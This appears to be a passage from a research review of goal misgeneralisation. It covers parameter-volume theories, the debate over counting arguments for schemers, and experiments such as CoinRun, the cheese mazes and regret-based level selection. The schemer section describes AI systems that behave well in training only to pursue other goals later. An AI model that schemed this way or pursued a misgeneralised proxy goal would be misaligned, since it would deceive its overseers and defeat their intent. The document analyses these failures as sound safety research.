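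|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for every network and dataset they tried, but it never disappeared. They conclude that as the data grow, the network's design matters more and the training method less. This may not hold for tied objectives, because extra levels of the usual kind do not break a tie, whereas extra digits leave fewer plausible answers on which the two methods can differ. The results with few examples, where gradient descent differs most from random choice, may therefore be the better guide to tied objectives.

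*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that how well random guessing generalizes can depend on a network's width and depth. In its simplified model, a product of weight matrices has to reproduce a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. As the layers get wider, random guessing eventually does no better than ignoring the measurements, although earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well. As a linear version of the model gets deeper, with suitably scaled weights, random guessing improves until it is perfect. So the volume of weight settings that fit the measurements cannot always explain what gradient descent finds, even in a simple model.

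Scherlis and Belrose think it likely false that training real networks is equivalent to sampling from the Bayesian distribution. Around a single minimum of the loss, gradient descent reduces error fastest in the steepest directions, so it produces a different distribution of parameters. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending in a particular low-loss region depends on that region's volume. They trained an image network with 3.4 million parameters to do well on its training images but badly on certain others, and estimated that it occupied a smaller volume than a normally trained network. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the result doesn't show that the difference in volume is why ordinary training avoids such networks.

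An older paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), shows that gradient descent with a constant learning rate eventually bounces around near a low point of the loss. With suitable settings, it visits the surrounding points about as often as Bayesian learning would. This result also leaves open which low point, and therefore which region, training reaches.

Elliott and colleagues extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning. In their version, n is the number of episodes, and *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible expected return, replaces loss. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This is true, for example, if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy.

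Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In one experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Agents typically learned in stages. At first they moved up or left at random. Then they headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally they went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The estimate of λ, averaged across 25 agents, rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with sudden jumps as regret fell. If training had stopped in the second stage, the agent's goal would have appeared to be the corner. Elliott and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation is arguably an example of a simpler policy being selected in this way.

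The stages fit the theory, but they would also fit if gradient descent simply learned whatever has the strongest training signal first. A commenter on the CoinRun post similarly suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than volume. However, the estimates of λ gradually fell during the last stage although the agents' behaviour hardly changed, which favours a separate pull towards simplicity. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relation between the Bayesian distribution and the end points of gradient descent is still unknown.

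### Counting arguments about goals

Some writers on AI risk count possible goals instead of parameter settings. *counting arguments in ai safety*, an online post, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The most disputed example concerns *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training only to protect their chances of pursuing other goals later. A schemer and a well-behaved system can earn the same reward, so this is another case of tied objectives.

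*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes a version of the counting argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. In this version, a system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal would give it a reason to try to earn high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers that earn high reward, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.

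Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the argument. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that memorises its training data can do almost anything on new cases, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that memorise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all the training problems right. Almost all of them fail on nearly every other problem, yet the network generalised.

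They blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. One could divide a die's outcomes by the angle at which it comes to rest instead of by its six faces, but treating all angles as equally likely would wrongly predict that dice often balance on a corner. Dividing the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half.

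Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more convincing. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that there also seem to be many ways to end up with a network that memorises. One reply is that engineers worked on memorisation for years and know methods that prevent it, but may not yet know how to prevent scheming.

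The parody is a convincing argument against giving every function or every goal the same probability, but it is much weaker evidence about ties between rules that fit the training data equally well. A function with no pattern has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 yes-or-no labels, and about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching 40. Training data soon rule out nearly all such functions, even if they are common among random networks. "Go right" fits every ordinary CoinRun level, so training on more of these levels does not rule it out. Networks rarely just memorise, but that is little evidence about which of two well-fitting rules they will learn.

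The number of possibilities can matter even when each is weighted correctly. On the curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted, the functions ranked from 1,001 to 2,000 have a combined probability of about 0.8 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the most common function. A thousand complicated variants can therefore be nearly as probable, taken together, as one simple rule. Judging whether schemers are likely would require knowing both how many variants there are and how much volume each occupies, and neither side of the dispute provides these estimates.

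Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as stored in a separate "slot" inside a system. They think talk of goals summarises behaviour. In their view, Fodor went wrong about the frog because he assumed it has one precise inner aim that natural selection has to get right. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to meet.

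This may solve the puzzle about the frog, but an agent that runs past the coin is behaving badly regardless of what is inside it. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which patterns in the training data will have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

A related argument is that schemers are likely because they can have very simple goals. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has no single meaning here. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simpler" just means "more likely", and the argument is circular. Lempel–Ziv complexity avoids this circularity because calculating it doesn't require knowing what networks tend to learn, but it does require a list of the system's outputs.

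They add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it was safe. This is a reasonable argument against expecting schemers, but the same tendency could favour a proxy. An agent that always goes right can ignore where the coin is, while one that seeks the coin has to change direction when a few pixels move.

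### How much separate runs differ

If volume determines which of two tied objectives training selects, it also determines how often each one appears over many runs. In the miniature agent with two terrain weights, about one run in five would produce a coin-seeker. If the proxy had a lead of 27.6 nats, fewer than one run in a trillion would follow the true objective. Engineers can compare runs that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that sets random elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If these runs often end with different objectives, either the objectives have similar volumes or volume does not determine which one gradient descent selects.

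Chance had little effect on which cue the networks relied on in the card-sorting experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, but the mouse agents varied more. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents with different seeds for each of twelve combinations of settings. In one combination, with the cheese in a random square in 70 per cent of episodes and a discount factor of 0.98, some agents went through a stage of heading for the corner, while others skipped it and learned to go straight to the cheese. The timing of the stages also varied, so a designer who stopped every run at the same step could get agents with different behavioural objectives from the same settings.

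Agents that behave alike can still differ internally. In the experiment with 25 agents, all of them were going to the cheese by the final stage, but their estimates of λ at that stage had a mean of 329 and a standard deviation of 85. The estimates were noisy, so some of this variation may not reflect real differences between the networks.

Chance seems to affect the result of training more when the training set is small. When Pakman and colleagues trained their deeper network on 30 handwritten digits with random batches, its test accuracy was 46.2 per cent, plus or minus 10.1 points. With 600 digits, it was 80.0 per cent, plus or minus 5.3 points. Even networks with the same accuracy could have learned different objectives.

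## What reinforcement-learning agents learned when two goals agreed

A game-playing agent can fail by skilfully reaching the wrong place, rather than just giving a wrong label as an image classifier does when it relies on the wrong feature. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first experiments designed to produce this failure. They adapted CoinRun and two other games so that two goals agreed during training but not in the test. Unless an experiment required otherwise, each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

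### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Generally ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze II | Yellow diagonal line anywhere | Red line and yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
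| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

The coin had some influence on the CoinRun agent. A character that runs right will touch some coins by accident, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how many by checking how often it would have touched an invisible one. The agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed the invisible one. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent with the coin always at the end, and it learned to go to the end. They describe the videos on their project page as cherry-picked, so the videos illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is.

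The figure for Maze II comes from 102 trials and leaves out those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Unlike in the first two games, the line appeared in random places, so the agent could not use position as a proxy and had to generalise from either the colour or the shape.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, it makes sense to pick up every one. In the test levels half the keys were useless, but the agent still collected them, which delayed its remaining rewards. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

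Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built their own versions of Maze I and Keys and Chests. Their test levels had at most three chests within reach, so they treated carrying more than three keys as a sign of hoarding. They also scored agents by the proxy, which they never used in training, and concluded that agents with low rewards were still competent enough to pursue the proxy.

### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

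To tell a wrong goal from a breakdown, Langosco and colleagues compare the agent and device explanations of a recorded path τ. They add up the probability of the path over the reward functions R that an agent might pursue, and over the fixed rules d that a device might follow:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the probability of each reward function or rule before the path τ is observed. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its paths. Bayes' rule then ranks the possible behavioural objectives by giving each reward function R a probability proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

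In the gridworld test, each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. The imagined agent headed for its square but sometimes moved at random. The imagined device knew only whether the cell ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and had a fixed response to each. Langosco and colleagues generated four kinds of path and calculated how improbable each was under the two explanations. A lower number means a better explanation:

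| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device |
|---|---|---|
| To the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| To the usual goal square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The agent explanation fits the second path far better than the device explanation does, even though reaching the path's destination earns no reward. If the logarithms are natural, the difference of 15.9 means the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The device explanation fits the mostly random path slightly better.

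The test distinguishes competent behavior from wandering, but it depends on which goals the researchers listed. They also generated the paths themselves and knew the answer in advance.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralisation in a policy made of readable if-then rules. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid and the lava never moved. Anyone reading the rules could tell before testing that the policy had not learned to seek the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralisation, because getting stuck is poor evidence that the agent was pursuing any goal.

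*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation. Like the argument from equal returns, the proof does not establish which goal an agent is more likely to learn.

### "Move right" and "move to the wall"

Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of their CoinRun agent to find out whether it was heading right or heading for the wall. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current screen, and training uses that estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. Both parts share the layers that process the picture. After training, the critic no longer affects what the agent does.

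The researchers first gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated how much each pixel influenced the estimates, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or turned back, but this one kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, yet the actor still moved the character right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the CoinRun agent as having navigated to the coin's original location, but this test suggests that the agent only passed through that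 location on its way right.

The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same levels and rewards. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases. A plausible reason is that the two had different tasks. The critic had to predict a number that changes as the reward gets closer, and the wall was a very good sign of how close the reward was. The actor only had to choose the next move, and moving right was usually correct long before the wall came into view. Neither was trained on what lay beyond the wall, because every successful training episode ended at the coin.

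A critic with the correct goal would therefore not guarantee an actor with the correct goal. The experiment does not demonstrate this, since its critic had also learned a proxy.

### What the maze agents saw

Saying that the agent in Maze II "prefers yellow to lines" describes its behavior in terms that suit a human observer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found two complications when they tried to reproduce the result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

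The first was that the game shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent saw it. This made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from not seeing the line. Those cases would not count as goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition, since an agent cannot choose a line that is missing from its input.

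Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze in which both shapes stayed visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so poor visibility did not fully explain this preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

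The second complication explains this. A colour picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from the green grid alone. On a black background, a green line and a yellow gem both show up in that grid, but a red line does not. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect the red line and the yellow gem but misses the green line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on black, the agents split roughly evenly between them. Differences between agents in that test accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line.

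The proxy was thus often "bright in the green grid" or "bright in the red grid", and chance largely determined which one an agent learned. Some agents used both grids, and some had stranger preferences. One preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so shape probably mattered to it. In a separate set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who trained a handful of agents would probably not see such a case.

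Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents usually followed the shape of their training object more than its colour. Each agent was trained to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The agents were then tested on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes they had not seen in training, with 100 episodes per pair. They were especially likely to follow shape if the training object was a cross, and black was the feature they followed least.

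The two studies used different pictures and objects, so they do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about colour and shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the biases of the type of image network they used. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, which makes their results for individual agents less reliable, given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

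Even so, the agents mostly chose as if each had ranked the objects, though the training reward had never required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out when calculating them.

### Goals left over from earlier training

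Brown and Young gave many of their agents a second round of training with a different object. These agents continued to value the first object's features, even when the second object had none of them, so the latest reward was not all that mattered. When a feature appeared in both rounds, agents valued it more strongly, and this hindered learning of the second object's new features.

They reproduced these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In an idealised version, each round of training raises the current object's value to a fixed target, which we can set at 1, and then stops. Suppose the model's sensitivity to shape is twice its sensitivity to colour. As in the linear example with k = 2, shape then receives four-fifths of any increase and colour receives one-fifth. An agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a blue cross ends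 up with these values:

| | Cross | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After the blue cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

At the start of the second round, the blue cross is already worth 0.80 because of its shape, so only 0.20 remains to be learned. Blue gains 0.04 of this, a fifth of what it would have gained without the first round. After the second round, the red cross is worth 1.16 and the blue cross 1.00. The model therefore predicts that the agent will choose the red cross more often, although its most recent training rewarded only the blue cross.

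The full model, with 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, predicted the agents' choices better than a version that used only the last round. A version that included both rounds but ignored their order did almost as well. The order of the rounds therefore had a real effect, but explained a fairly small part of the differences between agents.

### A maze agent with two goals

Brown and Young inferred what agents valued from their choices. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During that agent's training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5-by-5 square region in the top right corner of the maze.

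Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner forked. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them, so it had learned more than to go to the corner. Where it went depended on the maze. They could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese by using three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to get there.

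The researchers examined 128 grids of numbers, called *channels*, about halfway through the network and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. In many mazes, they could also send the agent towards a chosen place by changing one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels.

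The experimenters could not steer the agent to every location, and they had more success with places near its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing the channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also carried information about the cheese's location.

An agent that runs past the cheese may therefore still contain what it would need to pursue it, as the miniature agent did. But tracking the cheese was useful to Mini and colleagues' agent during training, because the cheese could be in any of 25 squares near the corner. An agent trained with the cheese always in one place would not have needed to track it, and might contain less information about it.

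### Followers, shields and trees

Langosco and colleagues set up their failures deliberately, whereas Shah and colleagues found one in an agent that another team had built to learn from others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

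Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still navigated skilfully around obstacles, but it followed this partner too and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

In the first of two gridworlds, agents get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and −1 for touching a monster. Shields bring no reward, but when a monster hits a shield, both are destroyed. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was a good policy. When these agents were run for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step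 episodes had experienced situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

In the second gridworld, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always helped, so "chop quickly" and "chop sustainably" led to the same improvements. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. The two goals had agreed only because the agent was incompetent, and its improvement created the first cases that distinguished them. In a version where the trees could die out, it learned restraint too late.

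Shah and colleagues' language-model examples are weaker evidence about gradient descent. In one, they showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for two unknown values before calculating an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked for the value of 6. The worked examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "ask at least one question", but they were part of the model's input and did not change its parameters. In the InstructGPT example, which involved advice on robbing a shop, one of the model's developers told Shah and colleagues that the ratings of such answers were probably quite noisy.

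Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples give little information about how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

### Why the proxies won

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective. A proxy might be easier because it uses simpler features or features that the network's design favours, or because it is *denser*, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often. An agent might also learn a proxy, such as collecting keys, because it is *instrumental*, meaning that it is a step towards the intended objective.

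"Move right" seems simpler than "find the coin", but the CoinRun experiments did not measure the complexity of either policy or vary it while keeping everything else the same. The best measurement comes from Elliott and colleagues, who estimated that their mouse agents' policies were less complex when the agents headed for the corner than after they had learned to go straight to the cheese. But their training separated the two goals, so the result shows agents moving from a simpler policy to a more complex one, not which policy they learn when the goals agree exactly.

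In Maze II, the yellow line was in one place, so its colour and shape led to the same reward at the same moment, and neither was a step towards the other. Density and usefulness therefore cannot explain a preference between them. The remaining explanations are chance and the way the network processes images, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the preference to the colour grids.

The number of keys weakens density as an explanation of Keys and Chests. With four keys and eight chests, the agent can open only four chests, so a perfect player would collect keys and open chests equally often. The only difference is that the keys come first. Langosco and colleagues also cite a 2010 finding by Satinder Singh and others that learners with limited experience can earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy reward. But those learners received the proxy as a reward, whereas the Keys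 and Chests agent received no reward for collecting a key.

The critic can explain how unrewarded keys get credit. In its simplest form, the signal that tells the actor how well a step went is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after it. Suppose a chest is worth 1, the critic's estimate is 0.5 before the agent picks up a key, and it rises to 0.95 afterwards because chests are everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.999, picking up the key gives a signal of about 0.45. If opening the chest ends the game, it gives a signal of 1 − 0.95, or 0.05. The key gets nine times as much credit although only the chest brings a reward. These numbers are invented, and the algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used also spreads credit over several steps, but the same mechanism could favour any useful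 step whose success makes the reward nearly certain.

Shields and partners also fit this account, since both helped the agent earn reward without being rewarded themselves. However, training in the partner case also included a separate task of predicting where the partner was. That task did not reward following the partner, but it added to the training pressure on the network to track the partner.

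An experimenter could test whether a proxy has to be useful to become a goal by adding a token that opens nothing but that the agent always picks up just before a key. In Sober's terms, there would be selection for picking up keys but only selection of picking up tokens. If agents later sought out tokens as well as keys, then something could become a goal just by regularly coming before the reward. If they sought out only keys, usefulness would matter too.

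## How many distinguishing cases training needs

If the coin is at the end of every CoinRun training level, an agent earns the same reward for running to the right as for pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. When they did this in just 2 per cent of levels, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably in the tests, and more randomisation helped further. The share of levels that penalised running right was slightly below 2 per cent, because an agent that runs right will hit some randomly placed coins anyway. The researchers did not try randomising the coin in any share of levels between zero and 2 per cent.

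Varying the position of the cheese helped less in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16 across agents. Agents did better in the tests as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a region of 5 by 5 squares, the cheese is away from the corner square in about 24 levels out of 25. These agents therefore saw far more levels with the cheese away from the corner than the CoinRun agents saw with a misplaced coin.

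A likely explanation is that a corner-seeking agent lost very little return in each of those levels. Suppose an agent goes to the corner first and then looks for the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour reduces its return by 1 per cent. Even if it loses that much in 96 per cent of levels, its average loss is slightly under 1 per cent, which is less than the loss from missing every coin in 2 per cent of levels. In general, the loss from following a proxy in training is αc, where α is the share of distinguishing levels and c is the average loss in those levels.

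### Classifying levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best by the proxy is also best by the true objective. They call it *C-distinguishing* if, for at least one policy that is best by the proxy, its return on the true objective is more than C below the best possible. If C is above zero, some levels fit neither definition, such as one where following the proxy adds only a short detour.

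The words "at least one" matter because several policies can be equally good by the proxy. If walls block the way to the corner, every policy scores zero by the corner proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although a particular agent might still pick up the cheese. If walls block the way to the cheese instead, every policy gets zero reward, so the level cannot teach the agent which goal to pursue. The cheese was unreachable in about 18 per cent of the levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated with the cheese in the corner, and in about 7 per cent of those with the cheese elsewhere.

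### When the proxy is good enough

The paper's first theorem, described earlier, shows that if α is at most the tolerance ε, a policy can pursue the proxy in every level and still come within ε of the best return.

The proof constructs such a policy. Following the proxy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The total loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.

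For example, suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01) and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best (ε = 0.02). A perfect policy earns 1 in every level, while a corner-seeking policy earns 0 in distinguishing levels and 1 in the rest. The corner-seeking policy averages 0.99 in training, so training may stop at it. If 90 per cent of levels in deployment are distinguishing, it averages 0.10. More generally, by the theorem, the policy falls more than βC short of the best return, where β is the share of C-distinguishing levels in deployment.

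Raising α above ε does not guarantee that training selects the true objective. With α = 0.03, a corner-seeker that earns nothing in the distinguishing levels averages 0.97 and falls outside the tolerance. But if it earns half the reward in those levels, it averages 0.985 and remains within the tolerance.

The tolerance represents everything that keeps training from reaching the best policy, so designers can't read its value from any setting. It should shrink with longer training, but the theorem keeps it fixed, whereas in the free-energy calculation enough data always favoured the objective with the lower loss.

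### Choosing levels by regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, designers can make them more common in training, but they may not know which levels those are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding them through regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return under the true objective, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A corner-seeker has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it isn't.

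In *minimax regret* training, one part of the program, the *adversary*, picks levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those levels. In the example, the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels as long as the agent ignored the cheese, without anyone having to specify that the proxy is the corner. The corner-seeker's loss on those levels would be 1, which is fifty times the tolerance, instead of 0.01. Once the agent learned to find the cheese there, its regret would fall and the adversary would move on to other levels.

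Picking levels with a low return would not work as well, because unsolvable levels have the lowest return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it with the same training methods. For most mixtures of levels, about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, and the agents failed even when the cheese was in the corner. An unsolvable level has zero regret, since even the best policy earns nothing there.

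Their second theorem concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve. On any distribution of levels, such a policy's expected return is within ε of the best. The argument has three steps:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε, whichever levels the adversary chooses.
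3. The levels in use are one of the adversary's possible choices, so the policy loses at most ε there.

With ε = 0.02, the corner-seeker no longer qualifies, because its worst-case regret is 1. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every distribution of levels must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. If the adversary can miss the highest regret by up to 0.05, the guarantee weakens from 0.02 to 0.07.

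The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters in a level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open only one and has no clue which is right. For each level there is a policy that opens the right door, but no single policy can be right more than half the time on the worst mixture of these levels. Worst-case regret is then at least 0.5, and reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels doesn't lower it. An agent could therefore keep following the corner wherever doing so gave a regret below 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined rule, which goes on to reduce regret in the remaining levels, could solve this.

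### Results in three mazes

To test these ideas, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and only distinguishing levels. *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests* used the familiar proxies. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese lay on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing levels. Picking up either the cheese or the dish ended the episode.

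The standard method, *domain randomisation*, draws training levels from a fixed mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with two regret-based methods. The simpler one, which they call robust prioritised level replay, stores 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the mixture, estimates the agent's regret in them without training on them, and keeps those with the highest regret. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels. The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it has just trained the agent on. In the main experiments, these alterations could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more distinguishing levels from one ACCEL had already found.

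Each method used one of two estimates of regret. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The other subtracts it from the best possible return, which a separate program calculates by solving the maze.

| Maze | Share at which domain randomisation generalised correctly | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
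| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | Worked at lower shares than domain randomisation |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation with the practical estimate |

With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the two cheese mazes, each training run lasted 200 million steps, or about 6,100 training rounds. If ACCEL drew 256 new levels per round, one for each game it played in parallel, it saw about 1.6 million new levels per run, of which about 16 would have been distinguishing.

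For every version of the regret-based methods except ACCEL with exact regret, agents followed the proxy when the share of distinguishing cases was too low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual agents trained with these methods on 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different square. Some agents failed to get the cheese when it was in certain squares.

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the practical estimate of regret. Distinguishing levels there had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. If the best return is 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 and currently averages 0.8, its true regret is 2.2. The practical estimate is only 0.2, so the adversary may discard the level. ACCEL's greater freedom made this worse, because it could multiply levels that the estimate ranked too high. The exact calculation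 avoids the problem, but it requires comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. Designers of a more complicated system would not usually have a program to find the best possible return.

Regret-based training also took about twice as long on the same hardware, because estimating regret requires playing extra levels. However, training longer with domain randomisation did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, when 1 level in 1,000 was distinguishing, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns, and domain randomisation was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

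### Why there is no single threshold

Correct generalisation took a share of about 10 per cent in two of these mazes and only 1 per cent in the third, while 2 per cent greatly improved it in CoinRun. These figures come from different games, so they don't show what caused the differences, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied one likely cause directly in Cheese on a Dish. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the location of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. With a single grid for the dish, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Adding copies of that grid made domain randomisation much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish.

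The copies contained no new information and left the rewards unchanged, so the share of distinguishing cases that training needs depends partly on how easily the network can use the proxy. Hermann and colleagues found the same kind of effect when they scaled up one of two features. Regret-based training did about equally well with any number of dish grids, probably because the adversary's choices depend only on how much reward the agent missed.

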